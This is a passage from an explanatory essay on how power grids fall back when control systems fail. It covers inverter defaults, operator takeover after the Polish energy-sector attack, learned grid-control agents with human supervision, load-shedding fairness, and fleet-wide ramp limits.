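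Voltage and frequency also don't reveal every local problem. Suppose 60 homes each export 5 kW through a transformer rated at 200 kW. The transformer carries 300 kW, but if the wires in the street are short and thick, the voltage at every home may still be acceptable. The inverters keep exporting, and the transformer overheats. Central software that adds up the exports could prevent this, but a single inverter can't because it has no data on what the other homes export.

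Measurements can also be wrong, as when the California solar plants registered a disturbance in the voltage wave as a very low frequency. If many inverters react quickly to the same high voltage, they can all reduce their output, which lowers the voltage, and then all increase their output again. Engineers prevent this by making the inverters respond gradually and ignore small deviations. Local control is therefore most useful in combination with the other responses. A device can follow a schedule or stay at its default while still adjusting to the local voltage and frequency.

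### Handing over to people

Human operators can deal with problems that no one programmed a device to handle. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* gives an example from a heat-and-power plant that serves about 50,000 people. On the day of the wind and solar attacks, the attackers also stopped this plant's controllers and set a password to keep staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and a water-treatment system shut down.

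Staff reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs. The plant was out of action only briefly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Maintenance was under way, so staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake, but they still restored the plant. However, they started the recovery while the attackers were still in the network, and the reset erased records that investigators later needed. The recovery worked because staff had good backups and could reach the equipment, whereas the wind and solar substations usually had nobody on site.

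For a whole grid, the equivalent is conventional dispatch, in which operators and simpler software schedule power stations from forecasts and keep reserves for unexpected losses. If their computers fail, operators can telephone a few dozen large power stations but not 100,000 homes, so they have to forecast what the homes will do and adjust the power stations to match. They can do this only if the devices in those homes have predictable defaults, so the two responses work best together.

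SA Power Networks' operators can override the automatic export limits in an emergency. These orders go through the company's server, so a home that has lost contact with it will not receive them. A separate channel would be more reliable, but expensive to install and maintain for every home.

People also need time to respond. NERC's standards require US and Canadian grid operators to be able to move a lost control centre's work to a backup within two hours, which is reasonable if equipment can run safely in the meantime. But in Spain, the grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large disconnection.

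### Learned controllers that can do nothing

The best-known tests of learned grid control are the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, which the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. Each entry is a program, called an agent, that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps and tries to keep it running as demand changes and lines fail. Many agents use reinforcement learning.

One of the agent's main tools is changing how lines connect inside a substation, which reroutes power without cutting off any customers. Suppose a line with a 100 MW limit is carrying 120 MW. If the agent finds a connection that moves 30 MW to another route, the overload disappears. If the line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects, and its 120 MW moves to neighbouring lines, which may then disconnect as well.

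At every step, the agent can also do nothing, which leaves the existing connections in place. Many agents do nothing while every line is well below its limit, and use their learned model only when a line gets close to it. This prevents needless switching and reduces how often a bad decision can do harm.

Doing nothing is a good fallback only if the grid can remain stable without help, just as the simple controller in the Simplex architecture works only within a recovery region. In the example above, doing nothing leads to the loss of the overloaded line. Grid operators normally maintain a recovery region by running the grid so that it can lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest. If a learned controller runs lines closer to their limits and relies on rerouting power quickly, switching it off may leave operators without enough margin.

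A person can take over from an agent only if the warning comes early. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an agent alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in its next actions is low. An alert 30 minutes before a line overloads gives the operator time to test several remedies in a simulator. An operator alerted only at the moment of overload can do little about it but may still be blamed. The approach also depends on the agent detecting when it is uncertain.

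Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose that separate functions monitor the AI's behaviour and check that its advice complies with the rules. They illustrate this design for supervised AI with a case study on power grids, but they do not show that supervision prevents blackouts.

AI is used more cautiously in control rooms than in the competitions. According to the same paper, GridOptions is the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission operator has used in its control room. It searches for several different ways to solve a problem and gives the operator evidence for and against each. A person still makes the decision, and seeing several options may make them less likely to accept a single recommendation without checking it. This process takes time, so GridOptions is better suited to relieving a congested line than to stopping a cascade. The paper describes the tool's method as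 optimisation, which is very different from a learned model operating the grid alone.

Official advice also favours human control. In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The principles include human oversight, failsafe mechanisms and plans for responding when the AI fails. These requirements are sensible, but they do not specify which fallback is safe for a particular grid.

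Some of the most urgent advice is unrelated to AI. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that US recommendations after the Polish attack include changing default passwords immediately and making suppliers enforce such changes.

### Disconnecting and sharing out the cuts

AEMO's rules require a large plant's generating units to disconnect if they lose contact with the plant's central controller. The units must reduce their output to zero within five minutes of detecting the failure, and then shut down. If they can't do this smoothly, they may stop one after another.

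Suppose a 300 MW solar plant has 60 units of 5 MW, and a new unit begins shutting down every 4 seconds. The last unit begins shutting down after 59 × 4 = 236 seconds, which leaves it about a minute to finish. The grid loses 5 MW at a time instead of 300 MW at once. After repeated failures, an operator has to restart the plant by hand with approval from AEMO and the local grid company, so that an unreliable link doesn't keep switching the plant on and off.

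If one plant disconnects when it loses contact, the grid can manage because it keeps reserves for such losses. Disconnecting is much riskier if many plants lose contact for the same reason, which an attacker could cause deliberately. If the Polish farms had been set to disconnect whenever they lost contact, the attackers could have stopped all 30 just by cutting their communications.

Disconnecting is also the wrong response for some devices. BSGIP notes that when a grid has too much solar power, disconnecting a battery stops it from charging just when operators most want it to use electricity.

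When the grid is short of power, the equivalent fail-safe response is load shedding, which requires deciding whose electricity to cut. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a fallback that rotates the cuts and limits how unequally they fall on different groups. The fallback would return the grid to conventional dispatch that can withstand the loss of any one component, and would exempt essential services such as clinics and lifts from the cuts. Operators could pause the automated system for up to four hours, a city official for up to 72 hours and a civic board for up to 30 days.

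Mushkani tested the load-shedding part in a one-day simulation with invented data and two groups of customers, a protected group with medical or accessibility needs and everyone else. The original controller, which minimised a weighted cost, cut 76.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). Of this, 49.7 MWh came from the protected group, although the published ratios imply that this group used only about a quarter of the electricity. With the fallback, the protected group lost 14.2 MWh and everyone else's losses rose from 26.8 to 62.3 MWh.

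The simulation shows that a rule can distribute the same total cut very differently, but it provides much less evidence about whether the fallback could save a grid. The original controller's cost formula already put the protected group at a disadvantage, which left a lot of room for improvement. The total cut was the same in both cases, so the simulation did not test whether the fallback could cut enough demand. It also advanced in 15-minute steps, while the Iberian cascade was over in about 90 seconds. Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for a real city.

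The mathematical guarantee also has a gap. Mushkani argues that if the fallback respects the limit on inequality at every step, it will respect it over the whole period. This does not follow if the groups use electricity at different times, as an invented example shows:

| | Protected group: use | Protected group: cut | Other customers: use | Other customers: cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First hour, 20% cut for both | 30 MWh | 6.0 MWh | 30 MWh | 6.0 MWh |
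| Second hour, 2% cut for both | 10 MWh | 0.2 MWh | 90 MWh | 1.8 MWh |
| Total | 40 MWh | 6.2 MWh | 120 MWh | 7.8 MWh |

Both groups lose the same percentage in each hour. Over the two hours, though, the protected group loses 15.5% of its electricity and the others lose 6.5%. The ratio is 2.4, twice Mushkani's example limit of 1.2. The fallback could avoid this by applying the limit to running totals.

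Rotating cuts also require someone or something to reconnect the first district before cutting off the next. If the failure has also disabled the remote switches, the first district stays dark until a crew arrives. Rotation is therefore a good way to manage a shortage that lasts for hours, but the grid still needs automatic relays for the first few seconds.

### One device and a whole fleet

Engineers have largely solved the problem for a single device. The device can detect that messages have stopped, finish its schedule, move gradually to a known default and respond to local voltage and frequency in the meantime. When contact returns, it can fetch new instructions. SA Power Networks has a test that installers can run before leaving a home to check that a new system communicates properly and obeys its export limit.

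That test can't show what will happen when many systems lose contact at once. A drop of 3.5 kW per home removes 35 MW from a fleet of 10,000 homes, but 3,500 MW from a fleet of a million. A default that was harmless during a trial can become dangerous as more people install solar panels, even if nobody changes a setting.

One remedy is for each device to wait a random time before moving towards its default, which requires no communication between devices. If 100,000 systems spread their starts evenly over 30 minutes, the grid loses an average of about 12 MW a minute. But on a street with an overloaded transformer, some homes would keep exporting too much for almost half an hour. A shorter maximum delay would relieve the transformer sooner, but the grid would lose power faster.

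It is also unclear who should make that choice. The local grid company knows what its transformers can carry, AEMO knows how large a loss the wider grid can absorb, and manufacturers know how many devices depend on the same cloud service. Each needs information from the others to set a safe default.

Tests on small groups could provide some of the missing evidence. If a grid company cut off contact with 1,000 homes, it could see how many devices ignored the ramp and, using the earlier example's figures, would lose at most 3.5 MW. But the test would not show whether one group's response can trigger another's, as happened among Virginia's data centres in 2026.

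An unreliable controller that keeps sending instructions is even harder to handle, because the devices' timers never run out. Operators could send a separate signal telling every device to ignore the controller, but an attacker who learned to send it could make the whole fleet change its output. Another safeguard is to limit how quickly any instruction can take effect. If the fleet's output could change by no more than 50 MW a minute, a mistaken order to remove 350 MW would take seven minutes, and operators might notice in time to cancel it. The limit would also delay a correct order in an emergency.
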